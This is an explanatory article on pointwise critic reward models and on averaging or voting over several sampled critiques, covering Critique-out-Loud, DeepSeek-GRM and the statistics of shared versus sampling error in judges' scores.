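# Pointwise critique models and voting over several critiques

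## What a pointwise critic is and how it is tested

A pointwise critic is a language model that reads an answer to a question, writes a critique of it and gives it a score. It is a type of reward model, a model whose scores stand in for human judgement or a check of correctness when asking people about every answer would cost too much. Developers use reward models to select the highest-scoring of several answers to a question. They also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains another model to produce more answers that score well. Because a critic can write a different critique each time it runs, it can also review one answer many times, and its scores can be averaged, summed or used as votes. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such repeated reviewing as an alternative to building a larger reward model.

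### Three kinds of reward model

Suppose a user asks "Is 91 a prime number?" and a language model answers "Yes, because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it." The answer reads plausibly and is wrong, since 91 is 7 times 13. (The scores below are invented.)

A scalar reward model passes the question and the answer through its network once and outputs a number, say 1.3. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, describe the usual build: a pretrained language model that no longer produces words, with a small "reward head" on top that turns the network's internal state into one number. The training data consist of questions *x*, each with a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers *y⁺* is

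σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. If a rival answer to the prime-number question scored 2.3, the model would put its chance of being preferred at σ(1), or 73%, but the 1.3 has no fixed meaning taken alone. Nor can anybody see from it whether the model tried dividing by 7.

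The reward model of Ankner and colleagues can still generate text and also has the reward head. It first writes a critique ("The check stops at 5, but 7 times 13 is 91, so the answer is wrong"). The reward head then takes the question, answer and critique as input and outputs a number, such as −2.1. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this kind of model semi-scalar.

A generative reward model has no reward head. It writes the score into the critique ("Score: 2 out of 10"), and a simple program extracts the number. Liu and colleagues use whole numbers from 1 to 10. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) allows half points between 0 and 10; in its preliminary tests, scores in steps of 0.1 were often unsupported by the evidence in the critique. Both scales are coarse, so they produce many ties. The word "critic" covers both semi-scalar and generative reward models,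 since both write a critique before they score.

### Scoring, comparing, and the two senses of "pointwise"

A pairwise judge would receive the wrong answer about 91 alongside another answer and pick the better one. It cannot judge a single answer, and the number of comparisons grows quickly as answers are added. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, whereas a pointwise critic gives eight scores. Hu and colleagues regard this as one reason why generative reward models do well on benchmarks but disappoint in training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, needs a reward for each answer in a group, so a pairwise judge has to compare the answers with one another and convert the results into scores with a rating system such as Elo. Suitable data are easier to find for pairwise judging, because public preference data consist almost entirely of pairs, while reliable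 scores for single answers require costly human annotation.

Researchers use "pointwise" in two senses. Wu defines it as scoring each answer independently, as the critics of Ankner and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues require only that each answer get its own score, so the critic may read all the answers first. Their critic, DeepSeek-GRM, normally receives all the answers in shuffled order and writes one critique with a score for each.

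A critic that sees "yes, 91 is prime" next to "no, it is not" can infer that one of them is wrong without doing any arithmetic, a hint that a critic with a single answer lacks. Scores given side by side may also depend on the other answer, which makes them doubtful as absolute grades. Yet published tables mix pointwise and side-by-side results. Hu and colleagues list DeepSeek-GRM, with 27 billion parameters, among the pointwise models at 86.0% on *RewardBench* (2024), a set of questions each with a better and a worse answer, against 89.0% for their own critic of 4 billion. The smaller critic probably won under harder conditions, since it saw one answer at a time while DeepSeek-GRM saw both.

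Liu and colleagues tested whether the form of the input affects their critic. On questions with several candidate answers, its accuracy differed by at most half a point between seeing the whole list and seeing one pair at a time. Both conditions included at least two answers, so the comparison doesn't test how the critic performs when it sees only one.

A pointwise critic can judge every answer by the same criteria without seeing the answers together. Hu and colleagues have the critic write its criteria from the question alone, then apply them to each answer separately. They tested this with Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, on three benchmarks with two, four and six answers per question. Shared criteria raised accuracy by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points, respectively, over criteria written separately for each answer. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this is at best weak evidence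 that shared criteria help more when there are more answers.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

A scalar reward model returns the same score every time it is given the same question and answer, so averaging repeated runs gives that same score.

A critic writes its critique one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a second run produces the same critique and, as with a scalar model, adds no information. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. With sampling, the critic may test 7 as a divisor in one critique of the answer about 91 and give a score of 2, then repeat the check with 2, 3 and 5 in the next critique and give an 8.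 Averaging the scores from several critiques reduces the part of the error that varies between them.

Hu and colleagues measured how much scores vary for the same answer by sampling four sets of criteria, with their evaluations, for each one. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters had a variance of 1.42, a typical spread of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. After training, the variance fell to 0.44, a spread of about 0.7 points.

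The choice between greedy decoding and sampling also sets the baseline for judging a vote. DeepSeek-GRM averages 69.9% over four benchmark scores with greedy decoding, 67.9% with one critique sampled at temperature 0.5, and 70.6% with eight sampled votes. Liu and colleagues report a 2.7-point gain from voting, which is correct relative to a single sampled critique. The gain is 0.7 points relative to the greedy critique, which takes about as much compute as one vote.

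### The unit of cost

A workable measure of the compute used for a verdict is the number of parameters the critic uses per token, times the tokens in each critique, times the number of votes. For a critic with 27 billion parameters that writes 500 tokens per critique and votes eight times, the product is 108 trillion. The same compute would allow one 500-token critique from a model with 216 billion parameters, or one 4,000-token critique from the original critic. For a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only part of its network, only the active parameters count. A model that holds 600 billion parameters in memory but uses 40 billion per token could write five 500-token critiques within the same compute.

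In the strict pointwise set-up, the number of critiques grows in proportion to the number of answers. Sixteen answers with eight votes each take 128 critiques, while a critic that reads all the answers together writes eight longer ones. The measure leaves out memory, waiting time and the reading of the question and answer, which is nearly all that a scalar model does. Liu and colleagues concede that generative reward models are far less efficient than scalar ones of the same size. Votes can run in parallel, however, and Liu and colleagues say that eight of them do not lengthen the wait much.

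### The tests

Most published results measure how accurately a critic ranks answers. Each item holds a better and a worse answer, and the critic is right if it gives the better one a higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. RewardBench established this format with 2,985 items, which *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) breaks down into 358 on general chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on reasoning and 1,431 on safety. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 answers. One part records which answers people preferred. The other, PPE Correctness, uses mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results, so the better answer is the correct one. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness with 25,845 items from 49 kinds of use. Some of its items contain more than two answers, and the critic must give the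 best one the highest score.

ReaLMistake tests whether a critic can detect errors in a single answer, and it is the only benchmark on which Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-GRM as a strictly pointwise critic. Results are reported as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The two answers usually belong to different questions, so a critic does well only if a score of 7 means roughly the same thing for every question, which ranking accuracy does not require. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reaches 74.3%, and Gemma-2-27B, the Google model on which DeepSeek-GRM is built, reaches 65.8%.

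Best-of-N tests a critic by using it to choose among several answers to the same prompt. Ankner and colleagues generated up to 16 answers to each of 500 demanding prompts, kept the one the critic scored highest, and used a large model as judge to measure how often it beat an answer from a stronger system. The result depends on the generator as well as the critic. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that strong generators got too many of the 16 answers right for the choice among them to reveal much, so they used a weaker generator.

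RewardBench is the most dated of these tests. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation and notes that its construction favours reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4. Papers from 2026 still report it, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) among them, but they put harder sets beside it:

- RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.
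- RM-Bench sets subtle errors of content against polish of style, so that a critic with a weakness for good formatting loses points.
- JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct from incorrect answers to difficult questions. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* puts even top reward models at about 64%, although Hu and colleagues' critic reaches 73.7% with a single critique.

PPE Correctness and RMB are also still used in 2026. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) criticizes the use of two-way verdicts and tests whether a reward model can rank several pieces of writing correctly.

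Scores on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, can mean different things because papers run the test differently. Malik and colleagues tested general-purpose language models both by having them rate each answer separately from 1 to 10 and by showing them all four answers and asking for the best, then published whichever result was higher. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows the judge all four answers, drops the questions with several correct answers, and reports the average accuracy of three runs. This average gives a steadier estimate of how good the judge is. It differs from a vote, which combines the scores for each answer and can change the verdict.

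Ties also distort comparisons, because papers score them differently. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers and take the first with the top score, which breaks ties at random, while Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie and less for larger ones. If ties count as errors, a critic that ties on 20% of pairs scores ten points lower than it would with random tie-breaking. Averaging several scores breaks most ties, so some of the gain from voting may come from how ties are scored. The results of Hu and colleagues fit this explanation. Averaging four scores raised their critic's accuracy by 1.0 point on RewardBench and 1.7 on RewardBench 2, but by 3.4 on RM-Bench, 5.3 on PPE Correctness and 2.6 on JudgeBench. They note that the last three benchmarks have no explicit treatment of ties.

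How well any of these accuracies predicts a critic's usefulness depends on how the critic is used. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of best-of-16 selection. The score was a poorer guide to training results. They trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, starting from an average score of 54.1 on a suite of tasks. Nine reasonable reward models, with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68, all raised that average to around 60. The three with the highest benchmark scores were built from a different base model than the one being trained, and they raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among top models. The reward models that Malik and colleagues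 trained for these runs were scalar, so the warning applies to critics only by analogy.

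## What averaging several critiques can and cannot remove

Averaging several critiques reduces only the part of the critic's error that varies between them. An error that recurs in every critique stays in the average no matter how many are included, so the gain from voting depends on how much of the error varies.

### The variance of a mean score

Write the score in the *i*-th critique of an answer as

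sᵢ = q + b + eᵢ,

where q is the true quality of the answer, b is the shared error and eᵢ is the sampling error. The split holds by definition. The sum q + b is the average score over all the critiques the critic might sample for this answer, so the sampling errors average zero.

The mean of k votes is q + b + (e₁ + ... + eₖ)/k. Let B be the standard deviation of the shared error from answer to answer, and E the standard deviation of the sampling error. The critic samples each critique independently, so the sum of k sampling errors has variance kE². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves E²/k. The shared error passes through unchanged, and therefore

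variance of the error in the mean = B² + E²/k.

This example assumes a 10-point scale with B = 1.0 and E = 1.5. For comparison with E, Hu and colleagues measured a sampling spread of about 1.2 points in their untrained critic. The typical error is √(1.00 + 2.25) = 1.80 points with one vote, √(1.00 + 0.28) = 1.13 with eight, and √(1.00 + 0.07) = 1.03 with 32. The first seven extra votes therefore remove 0.67 points of error and the next 24 remove 0.10, and more votes cannot bring the error below 1.0 because averaging does not reduce B.

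The effect on rankings is smaller than might be expected from these figures. Suppose one answer is truly one point better than another, and the errors are normally distributed and independent between the two answers. One vote per answer then ranks them correctly 65% of the time, eight votes 73%, 32 votes 75%, and unlimited votes 76%. Any constant part of the shared error, as with a critic that marks everything two points too low, cancels in a ranking, but it matters a great deal when answers must reach a fixed pass mark to be accepted.

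Psychologists have used the same algebra since 1910, when Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published what is now the Spearman-Brown formula. If R is the reliability of one measurement, meaning the share of the variance in scores that would recur on a second measurement, the mean of k measurements has reliability

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

In the example, suppose true quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 2.0. The recurring variance is 4 from quality plus 1 from the shared error, and the sampling variance is 2.25, so R = 5/7.25 = 0.69. Eight votes raise the reliability to 0.95 and 32 votes to 0.99. But the formula counts the shared error as part of the recurring variance. The correlation between the mean score and true quality rises from 0.74 with one vote to 0.87 with eight, then levels off at 0.89 with 32. A developer who checks only whether repeated scores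 agree could easily overestimate the critic's accuracy.

Votes share different errors depending partly on what changes between them. Under greedy decoding nothing changes, so every vote has the same error. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first carries that preference into every vote, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) warns that this preference can skew the majority even over repeated trials. If the order of the answers changes at random between votes, the preference helps each answer about equally often and mostly averages out.

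### Majority votes

Many critics end with a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" instead of a score. If each verdict is independently right 70% of the time, the majority of five is right whenever at least three of them are:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%.

This is a case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes independent voters who are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, adding voters raises the majority's accuracy toward 100%, and if it is below one half, adding voters lowers the majority's accuracy toward zero.

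Repeated verdicts from one critic on one answer are independent samples, so the theorem applies to each answer separately. The probability of a right verdict differs between answers, however. Suppose it is 0.8 on 80% of the items and 0.3 on the other 20%. A single vote is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), but voting gains much less:

| Votes | All items at 0.7 | Easy items (0.8) | Hard items (0.3) | Easy and hard combined |
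|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Taking the majority of five votes nearly halves the accuracy on the hard items. As the number of votes grows, the combined accuracy settles at 80%, the share of items on which the critic is right more often than wrong. Before that it rises slightly higher, peaking at 80.7% with 13 votes, because the majority is then right on almost all the easy items and still right by chance on a few hard ones. More votes make those chance majorities rarer.

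A published single-vote accuracy of 70% is compatible with either pattern, so it can't be used to predict how much voting will help. To find out, a developer has to run the critic several times on each item in a set with known answers.

### What repeated voting gains in practice

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, ran such a test. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items. In each one a judge reads either a research report or the log of a coding agent's work, then decides whether it meets one stated requirement and briefly justifies the verdict. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts. For the voting experiment Peng and colleagues took a fifth of the items and ran six models nine times each at temperature 1. The score averages the accuracy on requirements that are met and on those that are not. On the coding logs,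 the gains over one sampled vote were as follows, in points:

| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

On the research reports, which are much shorter, nine votes gained 0.3 to 0.9 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that three to five votes are a reasonable starting point and that anyone who wants more should check that the gain justifies the extra votes.

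The fall for GPT-OSS-120B follows the pattern of the hard items in the example. The model was right in most of its nine runs on 80.2% of the coding items. On the remaining 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% for a single verdict to 6.5% for a majority of three, 4.4% for a majority of five and 2.4% for a majority of seven. It is zero for nine votes by construction, because the same nine runs were used to sort the items into the two groups, and this sorting probably exaggerates the contrast at smaller numbers of votes too. The sample is also small. A fifth of the coding items is about 170, and if the subset resembles the full set, only about 29 of those are unmet requirements. These carry half the weight in the score, so a handful of verdicts could account for much of a three-point change.

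Estimates of how often a judge contradicts itself vary widely. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that repeated verdicts are 86% consistent at temperature 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less agreement when three models repeated their judgements on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of the items.

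Such instability mostly averages out over many items. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on 200 items per task and found 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores that were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. Repeated votes therefore matter most when the scores of individual answers are used, as in selection and training.

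A stable score may still be inaccurate, and a study of essay marking shows this most clearly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, at temperature 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine of the models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three reached it with two. The sampling variance, pooled over the models, was 1,877, which is a standard deviation of 43 points. Averaging three calls cuts the standard deviation to 25 points. Yet the typical distance between a model's three-call average and the human score ranged from 165 points for the best models to 243 for the worst. If further calls removed all the remaining sampling error, the 165 would fall only to about 163.

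Some of that distance is error in the human scores, because the collection has only one set of marks per essay. Much of the rest comes from how harshly or leniently each model marks. One model marked 30 points above the human average, and the harshest marked 189 below it. Sunkavalli estimated each model's offset from 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it, which reduced the average distance on other essays from 191 points to 160. Repeated calls could not have corrected this error. The models in this study returned only scores, in at most 100 tokens. A critic that writes at length may well vary more, so the balance between shared and sampling error may differ for critics.

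### Ways to combine the votes

In the earlier example, an answer claims that 91 is prime because 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. Suppose four of five critiques repeat those three checks and give the answer an 8, while the fifth finds that 7 divides 91 and gives it a 2. The mean is 6.8, the sum is 34 and the median is 8. A majority vote with a pass mark of 6 accepts the answer, while a rule that requires unanimity rejects it. The median and the majority vote discard the fifth critique, which is the only useful one here, though they would have given the best protection if its low score had been a mistake.

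The sum and the mean of the votes rank answers identically as long as every answer receives the same number of votes. DeepSeek-GRM sums its votes, and it can first drop weak critiques using a meta reward model, which scores the critiques themselves. The mean is safer if some critiques contain no readable score, or if a filter removes more critiques for some answers than for others.

A majority vote ignores how far each score lies from the pass mark. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) compared it with the mean score for panels of 11 or 20 small open models. On six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, the mean did better on five, by one to three points. On six datasets with graded scores, each method did better on three. The mean seems better for choosing between answers, though these votes came from different models and not from one critic.

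A probability-weighted score is a mean calculated from a single run by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable score (the mode). If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the mode is 7 and the weighted score is 7.4.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons with four models. They also tested other summaries of the probabilities. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench when each model scored single answers from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning first:

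| Summary of the score distribution | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |
| Mean rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| 1st percentile | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean less a penalty for low-end spread | 88.4% | 79.9% |

Almost all of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties. Two answers had the same mode on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Raising accuracy from 50% to 72% on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The penalty for spread in the last row lowers the score of an answer that might be bad, but adds only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

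This method is limited because a critic has already written one particular critique by the time it gives the score. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the score probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that for GPT-4o it shrank from 0.103 without written reasoning to 0.039 with it. The weighted score averages over the possible values of the last token, but averaging over the different critiques the model might have written requires sampling more critiques.

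When Wang and colleagues took the mean, written reasoning made the scores less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. This is evidence against critiques in general, but it is not conclusive, because the models dated from 2023 and 2024, the reasoning was a brief explanation generated with greedy decoding, and no condition averaged over several explanations.

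Unanimity is the strictest voting rule. Suppose a critic accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If every correct answer has the same chance of acceptance on each vote, and so does every wrong answer, requiring five unanimous votes accepts 77% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. If the critic instead always accepts the same 40% of wrong answers, unanimity still accepts all of them, and its only effect is to reject more correct answers. Strict rules suit mathematical proofs because a single real gap invalidates a proof, and DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes and grades proofs, relies on them.

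*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested unanimity among different models. Ullah and Serwadda had every possible jury of one to six open models judge 492 database queries, and ran the queries on ten databases to establish which were correct. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Juries of two or three did slightly better. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones. The study did not try majority voting with the same juries, so its results do not show whether unanimity or majority voting is better.

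### Votes from different models

Repeated votes from one critic have the whole of b in common. Votes from two critics have in common only the part of b that both critics share. A convenient measure is the effective number of votes. If n votes have errors of equal variance and an average correlation ρ between any two of them, their mean is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5, the correlation between two votes from the same critic is 1/3.25, or 0.31. Eight votes are therefore worth 2.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number is worth 3.25.

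The limit also applies to panels of different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations and measured an average error correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), averaging 32 judges left about 44% of the variance in their errors on one dataset and 34% on another. By the formula above, this is equivalent to roughly two or three independent judges.

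Different models share fewer errors than closely related ones. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and a new prompt for an existing family added little compared with a new family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on the research reports and 21% on the coding logs. If overlap means the errors two models share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent judges with the same error rates would overlap even less, by about 4% and 7%.

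None of these comparisons tests repeated votes from one model against the same number of votes from different models, but Sunkavalli's figures allow an estimate. For ranking essays on the same topic, the variance specific to a particular judge and essay is 3,471 and the sampling variance is 1,877. Twelve calls to one judge leave an error of √(3,471 + 1,877/12), or 60 points. One call to each of twelve judges leaves √((3,471 + 1,877)/12), or 21 points. The estimate understates the panel's error, because it is based on disagreement among the judges and so misses any error they share. They clearly shared some, since eleven of the twelve marked more harshly than the human markers and the panel's average was 88 points too low.

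Adding judges for diversity can also increase the error if the new judges are weaker. Suppose two judges have independent shared errors, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.0. Even with unlimited votes from both, the error of their average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 4)/2 = 1.12, which is worse than the better judge alone. Ullah and Serwadda likewise found that juries with weak members tended to rank near the bottom among juries of the same size.

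Agreement within a panel does not show whether the judges are responding to quality or to something else. Shin and Sala prove this for a simple model in which every score mixes two hidden factors, quality and a nuisance such as length. Swapping the two factors leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so no number of scores is enough to identify which factor is quality. Their method, VoirDire, therefore adds an experiment. It rewrites some answers to change their formatting, length or order while trying to preserve their content, has the same judges score both versions, and then gives less weight to the patterns of scores that changed. On 11 of 12 datasets it beat every other way of combining the panel's scores that they tested, by as much as 5.3 points of accuracy on RewardBench 2, though it needs labelled examples for tuning. In a separate test, rewrites with richer formatting shifted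 the plain average of the judges by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and the VoirDire score by 0.30. The method needs several judges that react differently, so it cannot correct a single critic.

Some errors may come from the task rather than the judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by a different kind of model and gave the items to three language models. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly supports one answer but the human label is different, so any competent reader would make the same "mistake". If so, rewriting the criterion or correcting the label would fix the problem, while adding judges would only make the panel more confident.

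## Critique-out-Loud: a written critique followed by a numerical score

In August 2024, Ankner and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of voting with a critic that sees only one answer. Their system, Critique-out-Loud, writes a critique and then uses a reward head to produce a score. They measured the effect of adding one critique to a scalar reward model, then averaged the scores from up to 16 critiques of the same answer, and found that most of the benefit came from the first critique.

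### Critiques from another model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had already added critiques to the input of reward models in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*. They had six language models write a short critique of each answer in 5,000 preference pairs, appended the critique to the answer, and trained a reward model on the combined text. At test time, the same outside model wrote critiques of the new answers.

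The results depended heavily on which model wrote the critiques. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning items without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, and 43.1% with critiques from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Even good critiques might not help a strong starting model. Command R, which had already had a lot of preference training, scored 90.3% without critiques and 87.1% with GPT-4 Turbo's.

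Ye and colleagues estimate that a preference pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 pairs without critiques. They base this on a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo critiques, which beat one trained on 200,000 pairs without any. Critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, made each pair worth about 18 pairs without critiques, but the advantage mostly disappeared when the reward models with and without critiques were both trained on 200,000 pairs.

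Ye and colleagues' method needs the outside model every time the reward model scores an answer. Ankner and colleagues removed this dependence by training one network to both write the critique and score the answer.

### Training in three steps

Ankner and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct chose the better answer. It also critiqued each answer separately, with instructions to discuss strengths and weaknesses but give no numerical score.

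Training starts from a Llama 3 base model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. In the first step, the model learns to reproduce the 405B model's critiques. For a critique *c* of answer *y* to question *x*, the loss is

L_LM = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁, ..., cₜ₋₁),

the negative log-probability of each token given everything before it, summed over the critiques of both answers in a pair.

In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes its own critique of every answer in the dataset, and these replace the 405B model's critiques.

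The third step adds a reward head and trains the whole network on the new critiques. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same as for a scalar reward model, except that the reward now also depends on the critique:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)).

The total loss is

L = L_RM + λ L_LM.

By this stage the model has written the critiques in L_LM itself, so it learns little new from this term. The term is meant to preserve the model's ability to write critiques while L_RM changes the network, and to keep the network from overfitting to the scores. Of the three weights that Ankner and colleagues tried, λ = 1.25 worked best for the 8B model and λ = 0.75 for the 70B model.

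### Why the critic trains on its own critiques

To test the second step, Ankner and colleagues trained another version on the original 405B critiques throughout. This training is off-policy because the critiques come from a different model than the one being trained. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 points at 70B. The win rate with best-of-16 selection fell by 3.31 points at 8B and 1.56 points at 70B.

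Ankner and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between training and use. Suppose an answer claims that 91 is prime, and the 405B model's critique points out that 7 times 13 is 91. From many such critiques, the reward head learns that an answer is probably right if its critique mentions no error. But in use, the 8B critic has only its own critiques, and it may approve the same answer after checking only whether 2, 3 and 5 divide 91. A head trained on critiques of this quality can learn that approval is weak evidence and rely more on the answer itself.

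### What one critique adds

Critique-out-Loud beat scalar reward models built on the same base models on RewardBench, by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. It scored higher in all four categories, and the 8B critic also beat the 70B scalar model on chat and safety. With best-of-16 selection, the gains in win rate were smaller, at 1.84 points for 8B and 0.89 for 70B.

These gains depend on the critic learning from its own critiques. Subtracting the drop in scores from off-policy training would leave the 8B critic about one point behind the scalar model on RewardBench, and critics of both sizes behind it on best-of-16.

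The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning before scoring. Both kinds of model learned from the 405B model's preferences, but the critic also learned from that model's critiques, which contain far more information than a choice between two answers. The 405B model was also the judge in the best-of-16 test, which may favour a critic trained to imitate it. And the critic uses much more compute, since the critiques that Ankner and colleagues print are about 300 words long.

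In a later comparison, Liu and colleagues found almost no gain over a scalar reward model. They built their own version of Critique-out-Loud and a scalar model, both on Gemma-2-27B. The critic averaged 68.7% over four benchmark scores, and the scalar model averaged 68.6%. The critic was 5.5 points ahead on RMB but 4.3 points behind on PPE Correctness, where one might expect written reasoning to help most because the answers are checkable. However, their version differs from the original in that the training critiques came from DeepSeek-V2.5 and the reward head sat on a separate copy of Gemma instead of on the model that wrote the critiques.

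### What fifteen more critiques add

To test voting, Ankner and colleagues sampled up to 16 critiques of each answer at temperature 0.5 and averaged the rewards. On RewardBench, only the reasoning category improved, by at most 0.70 points at 8B and 0.49 at 70B, or about ten and seven items if all 1,431 reasoning items count equally. These are the best results among the numbers of critiques tried, so the typical gain is smaller. Ankner and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues (2024) had found no benefit from this kind of averaging on the tasks they examined, none of which were reasoning tasks.

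Voting did not improve best-of-N selection at either model size. The critic generated 16 critiques for each of 16 answers, or 256 per prompt, but the selected answers won no more often than those chosen with one greedy critique per answer.

Ankner and colleagues then checked whether the gain on reasoning depended on solution length. They used the number of sentences, averaged over the two answers, as a rough count of reasoning steps. With the 8B critic, accuracy rose consistently with more critiques only for solutions of one or two steps. In the three groups with longer solutions, accuracy fell after eight critiques.

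One possible explanation is that longer solutions include more of the hard items on which voting lowers accuracy. But the groups may differ in subject as well as length, because the reasoning category includes both programming and mathematics. A program contains few sentences however many steps it has, so the shortest group may be mostly code. The measured differences are also only a few points within subsets of one category, so they could be due to chance.

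In the abstract for their NeurIPS workshop presentation later in 2024, Ankner and colleagues again reported the gains from writing a critique but no longer mentioned voting.

### Different critiques, nearly the same number

Liu and colleagues also tested voting with their version of Critique-out-Loud. Its average accuracy was 68.5% with one sampled critique and 68.8% with eight, a gain of 0.3 points, or 0.1 over the greedy critique. DeepSeek-GRM, their own critic, gained 2.7 points from eight votes. They attribute Critique-out-Loud's small gain to its reward head, whose scores hardly changed even though the critiques varied a lot between samples.

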